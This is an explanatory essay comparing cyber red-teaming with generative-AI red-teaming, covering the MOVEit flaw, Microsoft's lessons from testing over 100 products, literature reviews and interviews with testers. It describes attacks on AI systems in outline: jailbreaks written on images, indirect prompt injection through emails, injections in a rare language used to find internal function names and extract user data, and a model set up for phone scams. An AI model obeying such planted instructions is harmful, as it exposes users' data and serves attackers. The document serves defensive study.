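# Applying Cyber Red-Teaming Methods to Generative AI: Comparing Theoretical and Operational Risk

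## Security testing, red teaming and the two kinds of risk

In red teaming, an authorised group attacks an organisation as a real opponent would, to find where its defences fail. Computer security took the term from military exercises, and since about 2022 AI companies have also used it for tests of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other media on request. Many of these systems use a large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge quantities of text to continue a passage with likely next words. Red teaming in security and in AI shares some methods, but the two often differ in what they attack and what they count as a failure.

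### An ordinary software flaw

MOVEit Transfer is a Progress Software program that organisations use to exchange files over the internet. In 2023 it contained an SQL injection flaw, an old and well-understood type. A web application that keeps its records in a database has to turn what a visitor types into a database command. If the programmers paste the visitor's text straight into that command, a visitor can type something that the database runs as a further command, and so see records the owner never meant to show.

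The weakness in the code is the *vulnerability*. The most common definition in the glossary kept by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a weakness in a system, its procedures, its controls or its implementation that a threat source could exploit or trigger. An *exploit* is the input or program that takes advantage of the weakness, and a *threat* is whoever might use it. Here the threat was a criminal gang called CL0P. The gang began exploiting the flaw on May 27, 2023, before defenders knew about it, according to the June 2023 *#StopRansomware* advisory from the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The attackers planted a web shell, a small program that accepts an intruder's commands, on internet-facing MOVEit servers and used it to steal data from the databases behind them.

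The flaw now carries the identifier CVE-2023-34362. According to its *About CVE* page, the CVE Program is an international effort to catalogue publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, with one record for each. Vendors, customers and automated scanners can therefore use the same number for the same flaw. In its *Terminology*, the program defines a vulnerability fairly strictly, as a flaw in a software, firmware, hardware or service component whose exploitation harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. CERT/CC, a long-standing centre for coordinating the disclosure of flaws, defines it more loosely on its *Vulnerability* page, as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. This can include design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems.

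The difference between CERT/CC's and the CVE Program's definitions of a vulnerability matters for AI systems. If a user gets a chatbot to write hate speech, the output violates the developer's rules, but no particular line of code is wrong and nobody's data has leaked. This might count as a vulnerability under CERT/CC's definition, if content rules are treated as security policy, but it is much harder to fit into the CVE Program's.

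Suppose a company that runs MOVEit wants to find its security flaws before a gang attacks. It could order a *penetration test*, in which testers spend, say, two weeks attacking the file-transfer server within agreed limits, looking for flaws they can use to get in. NIST's *penetration testing* entry includes a version in which evaluators mimic real attacks, often combining several vulnerabilities to gain more access than any one would give. These testers might well report the SQL injection flaw, with proof that it can be exploited.

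A *cyber red team* would instead start from an objective, such as obtaining the payroll records, and take any permitted route that a plausible adversary would take, which might be the MOVEit flaw or a deceptive email to a clerk. The exercise would also show whether the defenders, the "blue team", noticed the web shell or the data leaving the network. According to NIST's *red team* entry, the purpose is to demonstrate both the impact of successful attacks and what works for the defenders. So a red team can succeed without finding a new software flaw, and a company can do badly in the exercise even if its servers are fully patched.

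### A generative AI product as a target

A generative AI product is software with one unusual component, the model. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account of the work of Microsoft's AI red team, uses the example of an assistant that summarises a user's email. When the user asks what came in this morning, ordinary code fetches the relevant messages (the retrieval step) and combines them with the developer's standing instructions and the user's question into one long text. The model then produces a continuation of that text. In a more capable version of the product, the continuation may contain a request to use a tool, for instance to send a reply. Ordinary code then checks whether the assistant has permission and, if so, carries out the request, while logs record what happened.

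The model itself only turns text into text, so how much an attacker can gain depends heavily on the software around it. Some attacks don't target the model at all. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite one in which researchers reconstructed encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot by observing the lengths of the word fragments in transit. The remedy was to change how the service transmitted data. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) also describe most AI systems as models inside many layers of traditional software, and add that attackers target the weakest part, whether that is the model or the software around it.

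A *jailbreak* is input that makes a model produce output its developer meant it to refuse, such as help with a crime. The person typing it is usually the one who wants the output. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a model that accepts both images and text, and found that it usually refused typed illegal requests but often complied when the same kind of request was written on an image.

*Prompt injection* is text that makes an AI system follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can type the text into the product (direct injection) or leave it in a document, email or web page that the system will read later (indirect injection). In an indirect attack on the email assistant, a scammer sends the victim a message containing hidden instructions. When the victim asks for a summary, the retrieval step puts the scammer's words next to the developer's, and the assistant's answer includes a malicious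 link. The scammer never had an account on the product, and the victim did nothing unusual. If the victim clicks the link, the scammer might steal data or install malware.

Prompt injection closely resembles SQL injection because in both cases text that should be treated as data is treated as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. But a language model receives both in one stream, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that such models often fail to distinguish system-level instructions from user data.

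People do not strictly separate the terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreak". Microsoft's team listed prompt injection as the technique in the image case, although the result was a jailbreak. For any finding, it is more useful to ask who supplied the text and who is harmed by the output.

### How the term reached AI, and what it lost

Organisations have long appointed people to work against their own side. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, traces the practice through the Catholic Church's devil's advocates, military wargames and the "tiger teams" that assessed the reliability of aerospace vehicles. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, Cold War simulations popularised the colours in the United States, with red for the enemy and blue for the home side. The computer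 security industry adopted the vocabulary and eventually hired many of the hackers whom companies had once threatened. Members of L0pht, a hacker collective, went before the US Senate in 1998 to argue for better computer security.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) made an early proposal to extend red teaming to AI, particularly to AI-enabled cyber offence and defence and to adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs designed to make a model err. Microsoft set up its AI red team the same year. The team says it looked mainly for traditional security vulnerabilities and ways to evade the machine-learning models of the time. In 2021 it still focused on application security.

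Language models and image generators changed red teaming. Singh and colleagues list three steps in 2022, all before ChatGPT appeared that November. In February, Google DeepMind used one language model to generate test cases that exposed bad behaviour in another. In April, OpenAI described how outside experts had probed its image generator DALL·E 2 for bias, harassment, disinformation and explicit content. By August, Anthropic had asked crowdworkers to write attacks on its models and let them judge what counted as harmful. In all three projects, people or programs sent requests to a model and examined its output rather than breaking into a system. The work changed because security teams were used to protecting systems from intruders and platforms from what users posted, but a generative model's output is the company's own content and can seem to carry the company's voice, as a practitioner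 told Singh and colleagues.

The public saw this version of red teaming in August 2023 at DEF CON, the annual hacker conference, where the White House co-hosted a Generative AI Red Team competition. Thousands of attendees signed up to test eight language models from different companies. The format resembled the capture-the-flag games common in security. Participants scored points for tasks such as getting a model to state a wrong answer to a maths problem with confidence, or to reveal a made-up credit card number the organisers had planted.

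According to CSET (2024), participants in the 2024 sequel worked on a single model and reported flaws in it. A flaw was behaviour that significantly violated the model card, the document that sets out how the model and its safeguards should behave. One successful prompt was no longer enough, because a language model can answer the same input differently each time. Participants had to prove that their input was statistically likely to produce the bad output. A team of judges spent the whole weekend assessing the reports by hand.

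CSET's researchers liked the added rigour but objected to the name in both years. After the 2023 event, CSET argued that prompting a model until it misbehaves is more like software stress testing than an attack on a network. Using "red-teaming" to mean only prompting leaves out AI systems that take no natural-language input. It also shifts attention towards safety (harm from misuse or malfunction) and away from security (defence against malicious actors), so people can overlook theft of the model or of data it can reach through a plug-in. A year later, CSET found that "AI red-teaming" had widely become shorthand for prompt-based adversarial testing, while most security people at the conference still took "red-teaming" to mean breaking into networks.

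Others made similar complaints. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed the research and recent industry exercises and concluded that appeals to red teaming as a cure for every risk verge on "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, object that red teaming, originally a critical-thinking exercise, has narrowed to a search for flaws in individual models. Singh and colleagues point out that OpenAI, in its GPT-4 documentation, observed that the term had come to cover activities that might be better called "stress-testing" or "boundary-testing". A cybersecurity practitioner told Singh and colleagues that his colleagues look at tests for fairness or transparency and say "that's not really red-teaming".

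Traditional red teaming, however, assumes an adversary, and an AI product can do harm without one. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore play ordinary users as well as attackers, including people in distress who ask a chatbot for advice. They think harmful output is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it by accident than when someone works to get it. Traditional security testers would have no particular reason to look for such cases. CSET considers both kinds of testing important but says that neither can replace the other.

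The ambiguity is most harmful when a company announces that it has "red-teamed" a product and the audience assumes that the whole product was tested. CSET (2025), reporting on a December 2024 workshop with participants from universities, government and industry, found that most exercises examined a model in isolation from the systems around it, and that participants knew of no agreed best practice. Even when a well-run exercise finds no weakness, one may still exist. "Red teaming" can also mean using AI to carry out attacks, as opposed to testing AI products. *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks* (2025) reviews this use of AI.

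### Theoretical risk and operational exposure

According to IEEE's *Vulnerability* overview, a vulnerability causes harm only when an attacker can reach it and is capable of exploiting it. NIST defines risk as typically a function of the damage an event would do and the likelihood that it occurs, a definition quoted in guidance from ND-ISAC, an information-sharing body for the US defence industry. Combining the two into a single figure is reasonable for a final decision, but it hides where the evidence came from. Testers in a laboratory can learn a good deal about what an attack would achieve and how often it works once someone tries it, but almost nothing about how many people are trying.

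It helps to distinguish *theoretical risk* from *operational exposure*. Theoretical risk is the harm a flaw could cause if someone exploited it, judged from tests and reasoning. Operational exposure is how far an attacker can reach the flaw in the deployed system, together with any observed attempts to exploit it, successful or not. These are working definitions, because usage in the field is not settled. People often use "theoretical" as a mild insult. Singh and colleagues report worries among elected officials and civil-society groups that government AI safety agencies would put "theoretical AI risks" ahead of the full range of harms, where the word means something close to "speculative". As defined here, a theoretical risk can be severe and thoroughly demonstrated.

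Adversarial suffixes seem to matter more in the laboratory than outside it. An adversarial suffix is a string of characters, often meaningless to a human reader, that an algorithm computes and appends to a request so that the model complies where it would otherwise refuse. The algorithm uses gradients, which measure how small changes to the input shift the model's output. Bullwinkel and colleagues call gradient-based attacks powerful, and AI safety researchers have given them much attention. But these attacks need a lot of computation and typically require full access to the model, which most commercial products do not provide. Handwritten jailbreaks circulate much more widely on online forums. So the theoretical risk of adversarial suffixes may be high, while the exposure of a typical commercial product looks low. Exposure would be higher for a model whose developer has published its weights,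 the numbers that training produced, because anyone can then run the computation.

The same Microsoft team found a more ordinary flaw in a service that used generative AI to process video. The service relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-handling component, with a known type of vulnerability called server-side request forgery. An attacker could use a specially made file to make the server send requests into the company's internal network. Anyone who could upload a video could reach the flaw without having to trick the model. Microsoft's engineers updated the component and isolated it from the network.

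Neither example includes a count of attacks. Circulation on forums only roughly indicates what attackers do. The team found the FFmpeg flaw in a test, and there was no report that criminals had used it, so the flaw's reach is well established but its use by attackers is unknown. The MOVEit case involved both reach and use, since a gang was stealing data through an internet-facing flaw. That flaw was a SQL injection, which was neither new nor technically interesting by 2023.

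MOVEit also shows why the two parts of exposure need separate entries. According to the FBI and CISA's timeline, a defender who checked on May 26, 2023 would have found no CVE record for the flaw and no report of an attack, even though attackers could already reach it on every vulnerable internet-facing server.

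## What AI red teams took from security testing and what they left out

The most direct comparison of AI and cyber red teaming comes from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. In *What Can GenAI Red-Teaming Learn from Cyber Red-Teaming?* (2025), seven researchers systematically reviewed 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. Six of them also wrote *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha and colleagues), which uses the review's counts to argue that AI red teaming is a specialised branch of cyber red teaming.

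### The stages of a test

A security engagement opens with *pre-engagement*, when the testers and the client agree on goals and limits. The testers then scan the target to see which machines and services respond, analyse which weaknesses in those services an intruder could use, and exploit some of them to find out how far they can get. Sinha and colleagues chart how often the papers in each group mention such stages, and they count attacks on ordinary software separately from attacks on an AI component.

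All 99 AI papers described an attack on an AI component, but none reported pre-engagement, scanning, vulnerability analysis or the exploitation of ordinary software. The 69 cyber papers covered more of the stages but included no attacks on AI components. The reviewers also found that the two communities work mostly apart, with their own conferences, researchers and resources.

Adversa AI, a security vendor, gives more detailed figures in *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming*, its summary of the review. According to the summary, 93 of the 99 AI papers studied only direct prompts. About 5% looked at the databases from which a product retrieves documents, and 1% at the pipelines that supply training data. Only eight papers reported responsible disclosure, meaning that the researchers told whoever could fix the flaw. These figures need some caution because the company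 has a commercial interest in the gap it describes. The summary also puts the share of jailbreaking at 85%, without explaining how that relates to the 93 of 99 papers (94%) that studied only direct prompts. Its count of ten stages in cyber red teaming and six in AI red teaming is consistent with the four stages missing from Sinha and colleagues' chart.

The zeros may partly reflect how the reviewers sorted the papers. If a security team wrote a paper about breaking into a company through its chatbot, a reviewer would probably file it under AI red teaming. Sorting papers this way would almost guarantee that the cyber group contained no attacks on AI.

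Papers are also a poor sample of the tests people run. A university researcher who finds a new jailbreak usually has no client, and so no pre-engagement meeting. A consultant with a client often can't publish the results. Counting papers could also make cyber testing look more thorough than it is, since a description of an ideal engagement can list every stage, including those that testers skip when time is short.

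At least one AI red team does some of what the 99 papers lack. When Microsoft's team tested the video service with the outdated FFmpeg component, it first scanned the services that the application used and then exploited a conventional flaw, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues. So the SEI review is good evidence about what researchers publish, which is overwhelmingly attacks on models, but much weaker evidence about what working testers do.

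### Whether AI needs its own institutions

Sinha and colleagues call AI red teaming a "domain-specific evolution" of cyber red teaming, and they consider imitating a real adversary the defining feature of red teaming. They argue that attackers take the easiest route into a system, so a team that tests only the model, or only the software around it, isn't imitating a real adversary.

Suppose one team tests the email assistant's model and another tests its software. The AI team reports that hidden text in a message can change the summary, which looks minor as long as the summary is only text. The security team notes that the assistant can send mail on the user's behalf, as the developer intended. Neither team has shown that a scammer's hidden text can make the assistant send mail. Sinha and colleagues point out that components that are safe separately can be unsafe in combination. Engineers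 can also build a secure system from insecure parts if they add the right controls.

They also argue that extending the security profession's methods should be faster and cheaper than starting again. Security testers already have written rules of engagement, structured ways to model threats, and procedures for coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw and the affected vendors agree on how to fix and publish it. They also have mature tools such as Kali Linux and Metasploit, each of which brings together many attack programs that testers can combine. The open-source tools for AI red teaming are mostly research code, often unmaintained, and mostly don't cover the software around the model. Cyber red teaming has also already adapted to the internet, cloud services and networked devices.

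According to Sinha and colleagues, AI red teaming is weaker without these habits. Researchers who study jailbreaks often leave their threat model implicit and compete over small gains in attack success rate, without asking whether a web search would turn up the same forbidden content. Disclosure is also weaker. In one case, researchers found a way to extract training data from OpenAI's model and told the company, which patched the flaw, but Google later released models with the same flaw.

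Sinha and colleagues propose mixed teams for AI red-teaming, built by adding either AI specialists to a security team or security specialists to an AI team. They don't claim that security teams are ready to take over the work, because AI fails in ways those teams rarely see. A single piece of training data can cause a failure that appears only much later and in rare conditions, whereas common software flaws tend to come from isolated mistakes such as a badly set access control. When a model fails, testers often can't tell why. Security teams would also have to learn attacks such as data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from) and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data).

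Supporters of the opposing view argue that AI systems differ from software in kind, so each needs red teaming built around its own problems. According to Sinha and colleagues, these supporters want separate disclosure centres for AI flaws and separate AI rules for bug bounties, the schemes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Supporters also argue that forcing AI red teaming into cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is changing quickly.

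In *How Red Teaming Goes Wrong in AI*, Bajema (2024) argues that the most advanced models require a range of strategies and that a tool recycled from cybersecurity isn't enough. A panellist quoted in Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Red Teaming Insights from the Front Lines of GenAI Security* calls AI red teaming "more holistic" than the traditional kind because it includes safety and ethics. The same article also counts testing the supporting infrastructure as part of the job, so it doesn't support leaving software testing to others.

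Sinha and colleagues reply that vulnerabilities in AI and other software don't differ in kind, even if the systems do, because adversaries don't separate their targets into AI problems and software problems.

This reply is convincing about attackers, but AI red teams also do work that involves no attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a test of an image generator for gender bias. The team wrote prompts about people at work, such as a secretary and a boss, without giving anyone's gender. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the resulting images by hand. This test has no adversary who could take the easiest route. If red teaming is defined as adversary emulation, the bias test is not red teaming, though it may still be useful.

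Sinha and colleagues advise teams to consult psychologists or sociologists about harms to people's wellbeing, and to protect testers from disturbing material. But the "evolution" then needs expertise and standards of harm that security testing has mostly done without. The comparison with the internet and the cloud is also weaker than it looks, because those changes mainly gave testers new kinds of machine to break into and didn't require them to decide whether a paragraph was offensive.

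Even a separate AI disclosure centre would practise coordinated disclosure, a method taken from security, so part of the dispute is only about who should run it. Someone who finds that a hidden instruction makes an assistant misuse a badly protected database would have to choose between that centre and a security one, or report to both. In the training-data case, telling OpenAI did not protect the users of Google's models. Either a security body with good AI contacts or a new AI centre might have passed on the warning, so the case doesn't settle which should handle disclosure.

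In *AI Red Teaming*, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, favours integrating AI red teaming into the broader practice of testing, evaluation, verification and validation, an approach to software quality that is more than four decades old. It warns AI evaluators against reinventing existing methods. CISA also defines AI red teaming as third-party evaluation, which on a strict reading would exclude Microsoft's team, since it tests its own company's products.

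On balance, the argument for merging the two practices seems right for attacks on deployed products, where a divided team will miss combined attacks. The argument is much weaker for biased images or bad advice to a person in distress, and a separate reporting route for such cases would not obviously harm the security work.

### Microsoft's hundred products

Microsoft's red team has tested far more than most published research covers. Between 2021 and October 2024, it carried out over 80 operations on more than 100 generative AI products, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues. Some were models that customers reach through a cloud service, and others were complete systems containing a model, such as assistants and plug-ins. The team devoted a growing share of its operations to harmful content, but it kept looking for data theft, leaked credentials and ways for an attacker to run code on Microsoft's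 machines.

Bullwinkel and colleagues draw eight lessons, and several would be familiar to any security tester. One is to understand what a system can do and where people use it. The team starts from a harm that could plausibly happen and works backwards to the routes an attacker might take. For example, larger models can often read text in unusual encodings, so an attacker may be able to use an encoding to hide instructions, but testing this on a small model that can't read the encoding would probably waste time. The setting matters just as much, because a model can do more damage when summarising patient records than when helping someone write fiction.

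Another lesson is that attackers rarely need the gradient methods popular in research, and that simple techniques become powerful when combined. In one operation, the team wrote prompt injections in a language that is scarce in training data and used them to discover the names of a product's internal functions. It then planted an indirect injection that led the system to generate a script that called those functions and, when run, extracted private user data. A tester who looked only at the model's replies might have thought the first step was unimportant. The operation also illustrates how language models amplify existing security risks and add new ones.

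The remaining lessons are more specific to AI. Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red teaming, which can look for new harms, from benchmarking, which uses a fixed set of questions to score models on harms already defined. Their example is an automated telephone scam. The team got a leading language model to accept the aim of deceiving people and supplied it with persuasion techniques. They then connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software so that it could hold a spoken conversation. This was a proof of concept, and the team gives no figure for how many people would fall for it. In the terms used earlier, the test supports a theoretical risk but provides no evidence about exposure.

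Two lessons concern how to divide the work between programs and people. The team built PyRIT, an open-source framework that generates attack prompts, sends them to a model and scores the replies. Automation lets the team repeat a test many times and so estimate how likely a failure is. Another model can do the scoring, which works well for simple questions such as whether a reply contains hate speech. Scoring is less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity or chemical weapons, where the team has had to ask specialists. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* adds that users of an automated framework still have to decide which failures to look for, a limit that better scoring wouldn't remove.

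AI red teams also need people to judge what counts as harm in different languages and cultures. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. The developers had used only English in the later stage of training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, yet the refusals carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. These languages are all widely used, and the team says less common ones need further study.

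The lesson that harmful content is "pervasive but difficult to measure" lends some support to those who want AI treated separately. A security tester can usually reproduce a flaw, explain it and rate its severity. An AI tester who gets a harmful reply may not know why the prompt worked or how often it would work again, and colleagues may disagree about whether the reply was harmful.

The last lesson is that nobody will finish securing an AI system. Bullwinkel and colleagues borrow operational security's aim of making an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. For the earlier Phi-3 models, Microsoft alternated rounds of attack and repair until the models resisted a wide range of attempts.

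All this is the team's own account of its work, and it does not include the number of flaws found, their breakdown by severity or the number the product teams repaired. In four of the five detailed case studies (the image jailbreak, the scam, the distressed user and the gender bias test), the harm lies in what a model produces. Only the FFmpeg case is a conventional security flaw. The team presumably chose the cases to illustrate its lessons, so they are poor evidence of the mix across 80 operations, or of whether Microsoft's practice focuses on model outputs as much as the published research does.

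### "Security theater" and the system around the model

The charge that AI red teaming is security theater dates from January 2024, when governments and companies were already presenting the practice as a main safeguard for generative AI. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues found in their survey that it was unclear what "red teaming" meant or what part it could play in regulation. *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), which Carnegie Mellon University produced after a workshop on its campus that February, reports a review of six industry exercises. Most of the exercises tested language models, and their threat models were broad.

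A broad threat model makes a red team's results hard to interpret, though it may sound thorough. If a company looks for "harmful output" in general, almost any finding counts as a success, and finding nothing doesn't rule out any particular danger. The company may also not disclose who did the testing, how long they had and what happened to their findings, so outsiders can't tell a serious test from a brief, casual one. Such an exercise is theatre because announcing it still reassures the public.

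Feffer and colleagues propose a remedy that looks much like ordinary security practice. According to the summary in *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), an organisation should define the goals of the exercise, tie them to a realistic threat model, and commit to reporting, disclosing and mitigating what the testers find. Microsoft's report meets part of this standard. For each of its five case studies, it describes the procedure, the weakness and the kind of person the testers played (an attacker in three, an ordinary or distressed user in two). It also describes the repair in the FFmpeg case. For the rest of the hundred-odd products, outsiders have little more than totals.

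Feffer, Sinha and Hoda Heidari all worked on the 2024 critique, the SEI review and *From Firewalls to Frontiers*. All three works conclude that AI red teams lack threat models and clear procedures, but they largely reflect one group developing its view over two years, so they shouldn't count as three independent findings.

Sinha and colleagues want testers to attack the software as well as the model. Majumdar and colleagues, who come from a different set of organisations, also want testers to consider the system's users and their surroundings, because some failures arise only when these interact. A chatbot that gives sound general advice about medicines could still do harm in a clinic where hurried staff paste its answers into patients' notes. Neither testing the model nor searching the clinic's servers for flaws would reveal this.

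Their framework has two levels. At the micro level, testers examine the model, as most AI red teams already do. At the macro level, they examine the whole system throughout its development, so red teaming has to start before the product is finished. They recommend teams with several kinds of expertise. This approach is closer to the older idea of red teaming as systematically questioning a plan. Singh and colleagues likewise observe that red teaming in other fields often exposes gaps in the organisation.

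It's hard to know when macro-level red teaming is finished. A tester can show that a particular prompt works, but it's harder to show that a project rests on a bad assumption, and harder still to measure progress in correcting it. The framework is a proposal. Its value depends on whether companies would give testers the access and authority it calls for, and the evidence from inside organisations is not encouraging.

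### Inside the red teams

Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming for generative AI or worked closely with it. They recruited through professional and social networks and asked participants to suggest others. They used the first two interviews to refine the questions, and the other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average. The participants included staff of technology companies, contractors, university researchers and people working on government projects. Most tested text models, and more than half had less than a year's experience. The group was young and included only two women.

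The sample is small and informal, comes from one country, and is tilted towards beginners. Ren and colleagues also left out two people who tested AI in textile manufacturing, because their work concerned faulty cloth and not harm to users. The interviews can't establish how common a practice is, but they can show that it exists, which is where the count of papers is weakest.

Ren and colleagues grouped participants' accounts of testing into activity before, during and after a test, and these accounts show some planning. One participant described a working day in which he reads up on new threats, designs a test plan with his colleagues and sets up an environment for it. He then simulates attacks, analyses the results and sends a report with suggested improvements to the relevant departments. This is more preparation than the zeros in the SEI review might suggest, though it isn't the same as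 a written agreement between testers and client. A contractor described his job much as a penetration tester would, as acting like a hacker to find problems in networks and systems.

In cyber red teaming, the attackers and the defenders are normally separate groups. Microsoft keeps a version of this division, since its red team only identifies risks and leaves mitigation to the product teams. Several of Ren's interview participants, however, did both jobs. One described colleagues who divide an app between them, attack their assigned areas and then work out where and how to fix the problems. This is efficient when there are few staff, and whoever found a flaw may well understand it best. But it reduces independence, because people who repair a product have some reason to think well of their repairs.

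Automation had progressed less than Microsoft's experience would suggest. Of the 15 participants in the main set of interviews, 11 had high hopes for automated red-teaming tools but did not rely on the available ones, which they found poorly suited to their needs. Sinha and colleagues also complain that the tools are immature, though Microsoft could afford to build its own.

Testing often came just before release, after the developers had finished the product. A test can still catch bad outputs at that stage, but it is difficult to make design changes, which Majumdar and colleagues think account for much of the value of testing. Few participants drew on research about actual users. When Ren and colleagues asked whom the testing was meant to protect, they got vague and differing answers, including teenagers, gullible people, and the customers of one shopping platform. One company recruited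 especially aggressive users, but only to act as attackers alongside its professional testers.

Managers could also stop a test for reasons that had little to do with risk. One contractor said his team had used a system to fabricate news of weather disasters, adding entertaining touches. The leadership at first thought the material might attract visitors to the product, he said, but later became furious and ordered the team to stop the attacks. "They want the blue team to win," he said. This is one man's account, and his managers may have had good reasons to be alarmed by fake disaster reports. Still, a test that management can end because the attackers are doing too well is close to what Feffer and colleagues meant by theatre.

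The study appeared in November 2025, after the SEI review, Microsoft's report and both critiques, so none of these works can show whether practice changed in 2026. For some participants in the study, the client or whoever assigned the task decided what to test. On a large social media platform, a team of four was responsible for an AI system that writes comments under users' posts. The members divided up a list of keywords they had been given, and each watched for harmful output related to their own share. They met to coordinate, but one member said they discussed only the assigned keywords and had no broader goal.

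## Setting the threat model, the scope and the rules of a test

Before anyone attacks, a security team prepares in five steps: it lists the assets and their value, profiles the likely attackers, maps the whole system, chooses the goals, and writes the rules of engagement. The example here is a hypothetical support assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up their accounts and sends replies.

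### From assets to goals

The most obvious asset is the customers' account records. The company might overlook the assistant's ability to send mail from a company address, which a scammer would find useful. A company that trains its own model has more assets to list. Sinha and colleagues name training data, training methods and model weights among what attackers may steal. They advise quantifying each AI asset's value, and the likelihood that someone will exploit it, before the test begins. The figures will be rough, but they help with comparisons. If the account records are worth far more than the secrecy of the assistant's standing instructions, testers shouldn't spend a week trying to get the assistant to recite those instructions.

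An attacker profile describes a type of attacker's goals, resources and usual methods. Sinha and colleagues want teams to build profiles from threat intelligence (what organisations share about current attacks) and telemetry (the system's own records of its activity), and to update them often. For the support assistant, the telemetry might show emails asking about accounts that don't belong to the sender. This would support a profile of a fraudster with a list of leaked email addresses, no inside access and the patience to send thousands of messages.

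A new product has no telemetry, so its first profiles rely on attacks against similar products and on guesswork. Sinha and colleagues accept speculative threat models as a way to discover new techniques, especially in research, as long as the models are grounded in reality and the test follows them accurately. Marking each profile as observed or assumed helps, because only observed profiles are evidence of operational exposure.

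The team can map the system by following one email from arrival to reply. The email passes through the mail server, the spam filter, the code that prepares the model's input, the model, the account-lookup tool and the outgoing mail service. The team notes what each component can do and with whose permission. If the lookup tool returns any account whose number appears in the request, not just the sender's, that permission probably matters more to an attacker than anything about the model.

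Once the team has the map, it chooses goals by working backwards from harms, as Microsoft's red team does. One goal might be "obtain another customer's address through the assistant", which is specific enough for everyone to agree on whether the testers achieved it.

Published guides put these steps in different orders. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* starts with objectives and scope, then turns to the system, its threats and the attack scenarios. Guidance from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) starts with the team, the budget, outside contracts, the test environment and the people to alert if something goes wrong. It leaves risk scenarios to the next stage. The order probably matters less than being willing to revisit earlier steps. For example, if the team learns while mapping the system that the assistant can also issue refunds, it should revise its goals.

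The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, released its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* in October 2026. The manual divides an engagement into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. The first three are preparation and roughly correspond to stages that the SEI reviewers found in none of their 99 AI papers.

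NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, described these phases in July, when the manual was still a draft open for comment:

- In planning, the team defines objectives, brings together the necessary skills and sets the rules of engagement.
- In reconnaissance, testers learn what they can about the target's design and defences. For example, they may infer which family of models a product uses from the way it refuses unsafe requests.
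- In surface mapping, they chart every point where someone can reach or influence the system, along with its data flows, its safeguards and its trust boundaries, where data passes from a less trusted part to a more trusted one. They then compare the map with known types of attack to produce a test plan.

The final version may differ in detail. NeuralTrust also has an interest in the manual's success, because the draft's appendix featured one of the company's jailbreak techniques.

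### Microsoft's ontology, filled in

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe attacks and failures using an ontology, or fixed set of categories, with five main parts. The *system* is the model or complete application under test. The *actor* is the person whom the testers imitate. The third part covers *tactics* (broad stages of an attack), *techniques* (methods used in a stage) and *procedures* (the steps needed to reproduce the attack). The *weakness* is whatever makes the attack possible, and the *impact* is the harm that follows. Where possible, the team matches tactics and techniques to two public catalogues, MITRE ATT&CK for conventional attacks and MITRE ATLAS for attacks on AI.

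The actor need not be hostile. The table describes two ways in which the support assistant could give away the same information.

| Part | A fraudster | An ordinary customer |
|---|---|---|
| System | The whole assistant, including mail handling, model, account lookup and replies | The same |
| Actor | Someone with an email account, another customer's account number and no inside access | Someone asking about a relative's order |
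| Technique | Prompt injection in an email | None, only an honest question that includes the relative's account number |
| Weakness | The model may follow instructions in a customer's email, and the lookup tool returns any account | The lookup tool returns any account |
| Impact | The fraudster gets a stranger's personal data and may use it to take over the account | The relative's personal data goes to someone who has no right to it |

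Both columns include the weakness in the lookup tool, which is ordinary software. Engineers could restrict the tool to the sender's own account, provided the mail server also checks that the sender's address is genuine. The prompt injection might still change what the model does, but the tool would no longer return someone else's record. A team that tested only the model would probably report the injection and miss this easier fix.

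Bullwinkel and colleagues note that one attack may use several techniques, exploit several weaknesses and have several impacts, and that a single weakness may need more than one mitigation. Their ontology has no category for how often anyone attempts the attack, so a completed table describes a theoretical risk, and the team has to record operational exposure separately.

### What a jailbreak gives the attacker

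Suppose a tester uses a jailbreak to get the support assistant to explain how to open a common door lock without a key. The counterfactual test compares what an attacker gets from the jailbreak with what they could get some other way. In this case the attacker gains very little, because a web search turns up the same explanation. They would gain more from a jailbreak that revealed a particular customer's address, since no search engine has the company's account records.

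Sinha and colleagues note that jailbreak research often doesn't compare a jailbreak with what an attacker could find through a web search. An attacker might also use a freely downloadable model with weaker safeguards. A fair comparison therefore specifies the attacker, their goal and their best alternative, then estimates how much time, money or skill the jailbreak saves.

A model can save an attacker a lot of effort even when all the information is public. Someone without training may find ten web pages that contradict one another and be unable to tell which is right. A model that answers follow-up questions could help. In Microsoft's telephone-scam test, the model added labour because it could hold a conversation that would otherwise need a human caller. It added no secret knowledge, since the testers supplied the persuasion techniques.

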